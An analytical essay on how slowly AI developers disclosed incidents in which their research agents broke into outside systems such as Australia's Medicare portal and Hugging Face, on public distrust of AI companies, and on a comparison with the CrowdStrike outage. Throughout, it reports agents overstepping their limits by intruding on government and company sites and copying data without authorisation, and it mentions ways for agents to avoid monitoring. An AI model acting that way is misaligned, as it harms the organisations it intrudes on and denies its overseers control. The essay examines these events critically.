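OpenAI says the same review found the activity at all four Australian agencies in mid-August, but it took longer to notify some than others. Counting from 12 August, it took about 29 days to tell Services Australia and the Victorian health department (10 September), 37 days to tell the New South Wales bureau (18 September), and 43 days to tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (24 September, the day of the prime minister's announcement). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since notified Australia of activity at a sixth government site, so the first list was incomplete.

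Hugging Face announced its breach in July, the same month it happened, so the public learned of it within weeks at most, compared with 97 days for Medicare. OpenAI confirmed five days after the announcement that its agents were responsible. The most likely reason for the faster disclosure is that the victim was a technology company that noticed something wrong, not that OpenAI's monitoring had improved.

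Smalley and Greig mention less serious cases from the same summer, in which OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, and copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, without permission from the people training them. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The agents may have behaved unusually badly in those months, or reviewers may have reviewed more of their activity from those months.

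Anthropic disclosed its four cases between 30 July and 9 September. In July it reported that its models had compromised at least three organisations, and two months later Smalley and Greig noted that it had not named them. Withholding a victim's name can be reasonable, since the victim may ask for privacy or may still be repairing the weakness, but it makes the company's account harder for others to check.

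Meta and Google have confirmed similar events. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. A disclosure date alone is not enough to calculate a lag, which also requires the dates of the action and its discovery. The cases from Anthropic, Meta and Google are therefore more useful for showing that the problem extends beyond OpenAI than for ranking the four companies by speed.

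Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes this as an apparent dig at OpenAI. Orr also said that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, so as far as the company knows, it has not faced this situation in Australia.

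### How the delay compares with ordinary data breaches

Long delays are normal in computer security. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put the average time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. By the same measure, the Medicare incident took at most 97 days, because the government had closed the portal by the time of the announcement.

The Medicare incident looks slow by a different measure. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days between an intruder getting in and the victim finding out. The median was 26 days when an outsider had to tell the victim. Services Australia learned of the agent from OpenAI after 84 days, counting to the day its staff read the email. Mandiant's figures cover only organisations that called in its investigators. IBM's figure is an average, which a few very long cases can raise, and it includes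 the time needed to contain the breach. The incident can therefore reasonably be described as slower or faster than usual, depending on which figure is used.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because ordinary intruders hide from the people looking for them. OpenAI ran the agent and had a record of what it did, so it should have been able to find the intrusion much faster than a victim who has to reconstruct it from a few traces on a server. By that standard, 54 days is poor, even though it is well below IBM's average.

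Under Australian law, an organisation that suspects a breach of personal information has 30 days to assess whether it must notify people. OpenAI's 29-day notification lag would have fallen within that limit if the rule had applied to it. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a September 2023 internal audit, which found that the agency was not completing its assessments within 30 days. This does not excuse OpenAI, but it shows that slow handling of breaches is not peculiar to AI companies.

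Ordinary breaches are also far more common than known agent incidents. According to ANAO, Australia's national audit office, 1,113 data breaches were reported in the country in 2024, up from 893 in 2023. Most got much less attention than the Medicare portal incident, even though they involved personal information and the agent is not known to have reached any. The reaction to the Medicare incident makes more sense as a response to what it might signal. Marles said it was the first time an AI agent was known to have gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's computer systems.

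### Whether it made sense to investigate first

OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying that it wanted to give the government a full account, which took time to prepare. This reason has some merit, because a hasty notice may name the wrong system, alarm people over activity that turns out to be harmless, or make a small security team waste time on an error. With billions of runs to review, a company that reported every suspicious request would make the serious cases hard to find.

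In this case, though, the extra time did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI investigated for four weeks before telling Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and it later had to correct that statement.

Waiting also meant that Services Australia could not repair the fault, and somebody with worse intentions could have found it during those 29 days. The agency also held evidence that OpenAI lacked, such as its own server records, which organisations often delete after a set period. An early warning would have let both sides investigate at once.

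A sensible rule would be to send a warning first and the full account later. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that an agent appeared to have entered the portal, that the details were uncertain and that more would follow. A false alarm would have meant a few days' work for the agency's security team. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the October inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

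### What has changed since

OpenAI has increased monitoring and blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, which should shorten the detection lag. Agents there now see stored copies of web pages. An agent that can reach only a copy of a government website cannot break into the real one, so blocking access also prevents some incidents. However, practising on stored copies prepares agents poorly for tasks on live websites, and a company that wants capable web agents will be tempted to restore live access.

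OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Any incident from that month still undiscovered by the October hearing was already more than ten months old, so OpenAI may well find incidents that went unnoticed for longer than Medicare's. New disclosures in the coming months will not necessarily mean that agents are behaving worse.

To reduce notification delays, Kwon promised to tell affected parties immediately and update them regularly. A week before the Medicare news, OpenAI had announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. It has also set up a taskforce of external Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year.

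These commitments are voluntary. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and the Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A law would have to specify what the Medicare case left unclear, including whether failed attempts count, whether the duty to report applies when no personal data is involved, and when the reporting period begins. If it begins at discovery, a company that monitors its agents badly could find incidents months late and still comply.

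Aviv Nahum, who runs the security firm Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that limits on an agent need independent enforcement. The same reasoning applies to detection, because most of what the public now learns about a developer's agents depends on that developer searching its own records, judging a case serious enough and choosing to report it.

The government also had its own 14-day delay to shorten. It has set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related incidents and told agencies to take stock of their old systems. Checking a security inbox more than once a day would cost less than either measure.

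### Whether delay makes people more afraid

A late disclosure gives people good reason to wonder what else has happened that nobody has found. If intrusions happen at a steady rate, the number still undiscovered at any moment equals that rate multiplied by the average detection lag. For example, if a company's agents cause two intrusions a month and the company takes 54 days to find each one, about 3.6 intrusions will be undiscovered at any time, not counting any that the company never finds.

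A long lag before discovery is weaker evidence that something terrible has already happened, because disasters are usually noticed quickly. An agent that shut down a hospital would not go unnoticed for 54 days. Undiscovered incidents have therefore probably done less visible harm, on average, than the known ones. The main exception is theft of information, which can be both serious and hard to notice, so the Medicare credentials deserve more concern than the statistics.

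Altman told the UN Security Council in September that AI might move so fast that people could no longer follow events or intervene when needed. A company that takes 54 days to notice what an agent did in an hour has failed to follow events in that sense. Such delays have mostly been embarrassing with today's agents, but they would be dangerous with an agent capable of serious harm.

It is much harder to show that delay has made people more afraid. Forlini mentions the late discoveries alongside a Politico poll in which two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Politico published that poll a week before Albanese announced the Medicare breach, so that breach cannot explain the result, though the Hugging Face breach might have contributed. Pearlman reports an Australian survey by JWS Research in which 44% of people saw AI as a risk and 17%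 as an opportunity. That survey dates from August, when the public did not yet know about the Medicare breach, so it is a useful baseline but does not measure the reaction.

The American evidence suggests that any effect is small, because several late disclosures were in the news before Quinnipiac's September poll found almost no change. Australians may have reacted more strongly, because Medicare is a trusted institution that most of them use.

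Even a clear rise in fear after 24 September would not show that the delay caused it, because people learned about the break-in and the delay on the same day. Separating the two effects would take an experiment in which everyone reads about the same break-in, but a random half are told that the company reported it the next day and the rest that it took 83 days. The experiment should include separate questions about fear of AI agents and trust in the company, because readers who learn of the delay may conclude that agents are harder to control than they had thought, or may simply think worse of OpenAI.

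## Why people distrust what AI companies say

Much of what the public knows about AI agents breaking into other people's systems comes from the companies that built the agents, and most Americans do not trust those companies' leaders. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This included 45% who had none, while only 3% had a lot.

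The distrust predates both that September's warnings and the incidents of 2026, though the incidents may have deepened it. Gottfried and colleagues report that 59% of adults in February 2026 had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) describes a CNN poll from May in which 69% trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users.

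People do not trust the government much more. In the Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. When Washington AI Network asked whose judgement on AI regulation people would trust more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive and 40% were not sure. Among daily AI users, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% their member of Congress. Voters have also changed their minds about which is the greater threat to the country's future. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% now name big technology companies, up from 35% in 2019, and 47% name big government.

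Gallup (2026) asks Americans every June how much confidence they have in various institutions. The table shows the share answering "a great deal" or "quite a lot".

| Institution | June 2020 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small business | 75% | 67% |
| Banks | 38% | 28% |
| The medical system | 51% | 28% |
| Large technology companies | 32% | 20% |
| Newspapers | 24% | 17% |
| Big business | 19% | 17% |
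| Congress | 13% | 9% |

People have lost confidence in technology companies, but also in nearly every other institution. Some of these declines look larger than they should because confidence rose early in the pandemic. For example, only 36% had confidence in the medical system in 2019, before the pandemic.

AI leaders nevertheless seem to be trusted less than the technology industry in general. Another 38% of Gallup's respondents had "some" confidence in large technology companies, for a total of 58% with at least some. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 24% had at least some trust in AI company leaders. The questions differ, and people may think worse of executives than of firms, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a 34-point gap.

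### Judging a speaker who has something to gain

People who cannot check a technical claim must instead judge whether the speaker knows the truth and would tell it. Few people doubt that AI companies know more about their models than outsiders do, so the distrust is mainly about honesty and motive. CBS News found that people think companies encourage them to use AI for reasons ranging from making everyday tasks easier to replacing workers altogether.

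An AI company's warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the company would be more likely to give it if the danger were real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company would warn the public 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 30% of the time if it were not. After a warning, they should raise their estimate to 25%, because (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25. But if they think the company would give the warning 90% of the time either way, perhaps because it is good publicity, their estimate should stay at 10%.

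A critic who shows that a company profits from talk of AI's danger removes one reason to believe in the danger, but gives no evidence against it.

Experiments that vary the source of a message show that people do make such allowances. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams attributed the same views on the justice system to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded few people when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more. An AI executive who asks for limits on AI should benefit from the same effect, provided the audience thinks the limits would hurt the executive's own interests.

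People may also forget where they heard something. Hovland and Weiss, in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), gave students identical articles attributed to sources they trusted or distrusted. For one on nuclear submarines, the source was either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Later research found that the difference disappears only under certain conditions. Still, a warning from a distrusted company could leave people afraid after they have forgotten who gave it. Neither experiment concerned AI, and the AI experiments described earlier varied what people read rather than who said it.

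### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news reports about a nearby nuclear power station would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. Slovic offered several explanations. Failures are easier to notice than safe operation, which usually consists of nothing happening. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Distrust then reinforces itself, because people avoid those they distrust and interpret their later actions unfavorably.

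All of this applies to AI agents. A million tasks that end without incident make no headlines, and one break-in does.

People also interpret new information according to what they already believe. Poortinga and Pidgeon found in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004) that British people's opinions of genetically modified food affected how they reacted to the same news about it. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that readers who already think Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is responsible will see responsible leadership in a warning from him, while readers who think he is a huckster will see more hucksterism.

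Late disclosure, as in the Australian Medicare case, damages trust, and Anthropic has been criticized for it too. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told US officials on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews.

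Two days before that briefing, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company would report a breach of government systems within days. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met that standard without knowing when it discovered the American incidents. But OpenAI's excuse in Australia was also that it was waiting for a complete review.

### Two messages at once

AI companies tell the public both that AI could be catastrophic and that they are the right people to build it. These claims are compatible, just as a surgeon can call an operation dangerous and still be the best person to perform it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. On this view, a careful company makes everyone safer by showing that caution is possible and by attracting staff and customers, whom rivals then try to win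 back by improving their own practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best if the careful company is in the lead.

That last step makes the argument hard for outsiders to test. If being in the lead makes AI safer, almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially also counts as a contribution to safety. Amodei admits a tension, since a company in the lead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices are the right kind of evidence because they happen when commercial success and safety conflict.

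The surgeon comparison also fails because patients can refuse an operation and an independent body licenses surgeons. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes an Axios column by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who take the companies to be admitting that "they don’t trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. Someone who believes the warning about danger has good reason to reject the request for trust, and many people apparently do both. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 74% distrusted AI leaders, so at least 47% held both views.

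Several lawmakers also complained to Curi that executives switch between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in one appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, objected instead to what he described as Sam Altman's view that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits.

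### Admission, advertisement or bid for rules

Listeners can take an AI company's warning about its technology in three ways. It may be an admission against interest, like a car maker's announcement that its brakes fail, which is believable because it should cost the speaker money. It may be an advertisement, since a product that could endanger the world must be powerful. Or it may be a bid for rules that only established companies can afford to follow. One warning can be all three, and a sincere speaker can still profit from it. The best way to tell them apart is to look at what the speaker stands to lose by giving the warning.

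Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is the most debated example. It argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on progress and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

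David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, objected that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). When Amodei outlined legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it.

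Sacks's question has a reasonable answer. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and may barely reduce the danger if they continue. Competitors that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law, which is why Amodei wanted government support. A sincere company in this position would therefore ask for rules that bind everyone.

A company that meant its warning would also act without waiting for others, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. In November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Holding back products presumably costs money, which supports reading the warning as an admission. But the effect on safety may be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the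 Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Sacks is not the only person to suspect Anthropic of seeking favourable rules. Lowe Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs to preserve an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extraordinarily fast. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would require its competitors to adopt testing that it already does.

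If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. However, Amodei's outline covers frontier developers, and exempting small companies would remove much of this advantage for large ones. The outline also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slow the leading companies first.

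A rule can help both the AI company that proposes it and the public, so the charge of regulatory capture is mainly a reason to have someone else write the details. Noah (2026) takes this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calling Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but warning against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. The public seems to agree. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

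Karpf's best objection concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law makes them. Evaluators who are invited by a company, and who earn far less than its staff, may hope for a job there. METR, the evaluation group that Amodei suggested, has at least published unwelcome findings, including an October report of several ways for OpenAI's internal agents to avoid monitoring. But publishing critical reports doesn't give METR the power to intervene. In Slovic's study, the only news that raised trust substantially was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained legal authority to shut the power station down.

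### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

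They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It equals *e* raised to the power of the average loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

This proposal fits the incumbency reading rather badly. A cap restricts the most capable models, which include OpenAI's own, and lets everyone else catch up. The requirement for safeguards could favour companies with large safety teams, but probably not by enough to offset the cap. The proposal fits the advertising reading better, since a company that asks for limits on superintelligence is also telling investors that it expects to be able to build it.

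The proposal is weak evidence as an admission until OpenAI gives something up, and much depends on whether the limits would constrain the company. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. If he is right, a company could technically meet the limit while its models kept improving in other ways. Kaplan works for a competitor, but anyone with the relevant expertise can check his argument without trusting him.

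### Warnings before a stock market listing

Both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes the timing of their statements look suspicious. Calling a technology the most consequential in history warns the public, but it can also attract investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January.

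The 17 days prove little, because companies negotiate investments of that size over weeks or months and the investors had better information than an essay. Calling a product powerful helps sales, but saying that the company may be unable to control it should hurt them. Warnings about agents that attack strangers' computers are also poor advertising to banks and hospitals, which buy software they can rely on.

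Karpf concludes instead from the planned listing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". The listing suggests that safety has not displaced commercial ambition at Anthropic. It does not show that the warning is false, because someone who believes a careful company must stay in the lead would want the money it would raise.

Going public also gives a company a more ordinary reason to be candid. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue companies that conceal them. Some warnings may therefore reflect legal advice as well as conscience or marketing. Curi reports that the companies often publish bad news on Friday nights and weekends, and that regulators wonder whether the companies are trying to correct damaging stories quietly before their listings or are just inexperienced.

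### People who resigned

An employee who resigns to give a warning has usually given up more than an executive who gives one and stays. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Two safety researchers still at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account, though they had more to lose by agreeing than by keeping quiet. Fortune (2026) quotes Benton calling it "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell".

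*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports Sacks's suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. Amodei's essay followed within days, which is consistent with that suggestion. But Coxon accused both Anthropic and its main rival of recklessness, which is not consistent with it, because Anthropic's commercial advantage depends partly on its reputation as the responsible company. Amodei may have brought forward an essay because the resignation had drawn attention to the subject.

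David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson knew how the company produced its safety reports, so his departure bears on whether outsiders should believe them, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous future AI will be.

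Resignations are imperfect evidence. People who leave may have grievances or want public attention, and colleagues who disagree with them and stay rarely make the news. Still, the advertising and incumbency explanations account for resignations much less well than for an executive's essay.

People can also judge AI companies by their past forecasts rather than their motives. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), Bregman says he gave up his scepticism because the people with the most alarming views had predicted AI's progress better than their critics. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), a review of 18 months of forecasts, partly supports this. It found that company leaders had expected slightly too much progress, while most other groups had expected far too little. This is a good reason to take the companies' forecasts of capability seriously, but it is weaker support for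 their forecasts of catastrophe, because nobody has a track record of predicting an event that has never happened.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says instead that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on the public. The industry has spread the idea but did not invent it. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, long before companies sold chatbots.

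### Gardels and the case for candour

Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, argues that an admission of danger by the people in charge does not calm anybody. Gardels writes that once Amodei had conceded that control might be slipping, slowing down no longer seemed enough, and the question became whether any safeguards could stop AI from escaping human control. Gardels also recalls the advice of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, to "pull the plug" if agents start communicating in ways people cannot understand. When an outsider warns of danger, people can still take comfort in the thought that the experts know better, but they lose that comfort when an expert gives the same warning.

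The essay also shows how a concession can become more frightening as others repeat it. Gardels quotes Amodei as saying that the pace of improvement must slow and that "it" could outrun human control and should go ahead "very carefully, if at all". The quotation joins separate passages and omits a remark between them that progress "will still seem fast". In the original, "it" refers to AI building its own successors, not to AI progress in general. Gardels also welcomes a delay to Anthropic's stock market listing, which conflicts with Karpf's account.

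The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support Gardels's claim, but Quinnipiac's polling on everyday harm barely changed after that September's warnings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives one possible reason, arguing that people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with information that has no connection to their own lives. If so, many people will turn their attention away from warnings about extinction.

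Even if candour raises anxiety, it can be justified when the danger is real and people can do something about it. Research on health campaigns suggests that the second condition is important. A meta-analysis by Witte and Allen (2000) found that frightening messages worked best when they also convinced people that they could act effectively. When messages didn't do this, people tended to become defensive.

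False reassurance can damage public trust. For years British ministers told the public that beef was safe despite BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. The official inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote, but that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake and left the public feeling betrayed. An AI company that played down its own fears would similarly risk losing what little trust it has earned.

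AI companies have been freer with predictions about future danger than with details of their past conduct. Outsiders can't easily check a prediction about superintelligence, but they can check an incident date, an activity log or a list of affected organisations. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found in April 2025 that 73% of Americans thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, and essays about the future do little to answer that complaint.

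### Whether distrust causes fear

Distrust of AI companies could easily cause fear of AI, because a dangerous technology seems more dangerous when the people in charge of it seem careless. Fear could also cause distrust, as frightened people look for someone to blame. Or both could come from a broader attitude to technology, business or politics.

*Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) used a British survey to test whether trust in regulators shapes people's general view of genetically modified food or results from it. Trust looked more like a consequence than a cause. If trust in AI companies works the same way, a company that improves its conduct may gain less public support than it expects.

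Political trends in the United States are harder to fit into one explanation. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats distrusted AI companies. By February 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Over the same period, concern about extinction rose sharply among liberals in YouGov's polls, as one would expect if fear were connected to distrust. But it hardly fell among conservatives, even though Republicans' distrust had declined. These are different surveys of slightly different groups, but the mismatch is evidence against the idea that fear of AI simply rises and falls with distrust of the companies.

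Confidence in government changed even more. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Guskin and Schreier suggest this may be because a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one. Some distrust about AI is therefore probably distrust of whoever is in power, and it may extend to executives who appear beside President Trump.

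Distrust of technology companies and concern about AI match more closely when people are grouped by age. In Gallup's June survey, 56% of adults under 35 had very little confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over. Young adults are also the group whose concern about AI has risen most since 2023. They may fear AI because they distrust the companies, or they may blame both for a difficult job market.

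People in many other countries trust the same companies much more. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen over the year in nearly every country it tracked, and that distrust was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. In Asia, Africa and South America, the share who trusted AI brands exceeded the share who did not by around 50 points on average. People there use products from the same companies, so the companies' record of incidents cannot fully explain American distrust. However, they may have heard much less about that record, since the companies' executives publish their warnings in English and aim them mainly at Washington.

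## How the 2024 CrowdStrike outage compares with AI incidents

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The outage did far more measurable damage than the AI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. But CrowdStrike found the problem within 78 minutes and published a detailed technical explanation within three weeks.

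### How a missing value crashed the computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor, which runs on each customer's computer and checks for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that manages memory, files and all other programs. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies run code there. Kernel code can monitor activity across the whole system, can load early enough to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs, and is hard for an attacker to switch off. But it "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". Windows can close a word processor that tries to read memory it shouldn't, but the same error in kernel code may stop the whole computer.

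CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the program in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out small files called Rapid Response Content, which the existing program uses to recognize new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these files as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers had much less control over when they arrived.

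The fault dates from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new detection rules had 21 fields, each to be compared with one piece of information about an event, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 pieces. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in its 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to check the missing piece.

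On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to compare that pattern with a 21st value, but it had only 20. It stored these as a list of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. The sensor read one place past the end of the list and found an unrelated number. It checked only that the number wasn't zero, then used it as an address to read text from. The address was not valid, so Windows crashed.

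CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the same error the other way round, stating that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21.

### Why testing missed it and people had to repair machines by hand

CrowdStrike had tested the new feature, but all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field, as the early rules had, so the tests missed the problem. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked each rule before release. It was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved the faulty rule. CrowdStrike then relied on the validator, a stress test from March and the success of four earlier rules.

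Two common precautions would have limited the damage even if nobody had noticed the mismatch. The sensor could have checked the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike could also have sent the update to a few machines first. If it had started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many of the others kept crashing at startup before they could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a workaround for machines that could not stay online. According to GeekWire, somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the faulty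 file. This is simple on one laptop but takes a very long time for an airline with thousands of machines. By 29 July about 99% of the sensors were back online, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

### What the outage cost

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was widespread despite this small share because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. A statement by the ACM, a professional society of computer scientists, lists airlines, hospitals, banks, government agencies and 911 emergency systems among those affected. Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024) reports tens of thousands of cancelled or delayed flights. Mark's *Bad Buzz for Delta after CrowdStrike fiasco*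 (2024) identifies Delta as the worst-affected airline, with more than 6,000 cancellations in less than a week.

The most common figure for the losses is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It covers direct losses to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The outage disrupted about a quarter of these companies, at an average cost of around $44 million each. Healthcare companies lost an estimated $1.94 billion, banks $1.15 billion and the six airlines $860 million.

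These are estimates from a model, not totals from company accounts, and Parametrix sells insurance against this kind of outage. But the true worldwide cost was probably higher. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) leaves out knock-on losses, smaller companies, foreign companies and public hospitals. It also puts no value on stranded passengers' time or any harm to patients whose care was delayed. Insurers expected to pay much less than the total. Fortune (2024) gives two other forecasts of insured losses, which together range from $300 million to $1.5 billion.

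### How alarmed people were

Nobody had predicted the date of the outage, unlike that of the millennium bug, so there was no build-up of public fear to measure. Polls taken afterwards show that people noticed the outage and cared about it, but provide little evidence of whether it frightened them.

Ipsos (2024) surveyed 1,081 American adults on 23 and 24 July and found that 73% were familiar with the outage, compared with 88% for the shooting of Donald Trump ten days before the poll began. Slightly more people cared "a lot" about the outage (52%) than about the shooting (49%). Caring might mean fear of another outage, sympathy for travellers or annoyance about a ruined holiday. Ipsos also asks regularly whether the world is changing too fast, and the share who agreed was almost the same as in late June (78%, up from 77%).

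Most people were not directly affected. On 20 July, 18% of 2,511 Americans told YouGov that the disruption had affected them in some way. A week after the outage, CivicScience (2024) put the share at over a quarter overall and more than a third among air travellers. It also reported a significant rise in concern about the security of technology infrastructure.

Other news soon competed for attention. The Economist/YouGov (2024) polled Americans from 21 to 23 July, as President Biden withdrew from the election. The published questions included one about favourite Olympic sports but none about the outage. This is only weak evidence that interest in the outage had faded, because the pollster left 68 other questions unpublished.

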